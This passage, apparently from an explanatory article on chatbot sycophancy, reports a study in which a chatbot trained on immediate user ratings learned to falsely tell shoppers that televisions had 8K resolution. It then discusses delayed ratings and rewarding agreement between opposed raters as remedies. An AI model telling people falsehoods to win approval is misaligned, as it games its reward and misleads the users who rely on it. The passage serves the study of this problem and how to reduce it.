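When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' actual scores fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the ratings came after the shopper learned whether the product met the requirement, satisfaction and actual scores both rose, and the chatbot said that no television qualified. The researchers found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. In a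 separate study with human participants, the chatbot trained on delayed ratings also gave people better results and left them more satisfied.

Delaying the rating works here because the shopper eventually finds out the truth. Delay could also help with corrections. In the trust calculation, trust rose above its starting level if the reader later learned that the source had been right, so a late rating would reward a correction that an early rating would penalise. However, the training used a language model to play the shoppers, and simulated users can be poor guides to how real people react.

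Many false beliefs are also harder to check than whether a television has a certain feature. Someone who wrongly thinks that crime is rising may believe it for years and remain grateful to the chatbot that agreed. For such beliefs, a delayed rating would have to come after the person has seen reliable evidence, which would make it partly a check on accuracy. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but people can stay satisfied with a false answer for a long time.

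### Agreement between opposed raters

Developers could also reward answers that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, works this way. It displays a note publicly only if people whose past ratings tended to differ agree that it is helpful.

The idea is to split each rating into two parts:

*rating = general quality + fit with the rater's side*

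With two equally large camps, the average of their ratings estimates a message's general quality, and half the difference estimates how far it favours one side. In the Morning Consult sample, for example, adding the 2016 crime fact-check to the article raised its accuracy rating by 0.40 points among Clinton supporters and lowered it by 0.17 among Trump supporters. General quality therefore rose by about 0.12 points, and the effect of favouring one side was about 0.29. A reward based on general quality would favour the fact-check, but one based only on Trump supporters' ratings would penalise it.

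The margin is narrow, and the same calculation for fairness gives a gain of only 0.01. A stricter rule requiring both camps to prefer the corrected article would have rejected a fact-check that made both camps' beliefs more accurate. The method could therefore teach a model to avoid any fact that one side dislikes, which might make the model seem balanced but would not make it more truthful.

The method also needs raters who disagree about the claim in question. Democrats and Republicans may share a misconception about what Marmite contains, and then both may prefer the answer that repeats it. In a personal quarrel, the natural opposing rater is the other person, who is not part of the conversation.

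Some indirect evidence is encouraging. Community Alignment, which deliberately recruited raters with different values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters to help reduce sycophancy, and OpenAI has said that it is exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. But Community Alignment's raters did not have to agree on an answer, and the dataset differs from the others in many ways. A fair test would collect ratings of the same answers from people on both sides of an issue, train one model on the average rating and another on the part of the ratings that both sides share, and then measure how often each model corrects a false claim.
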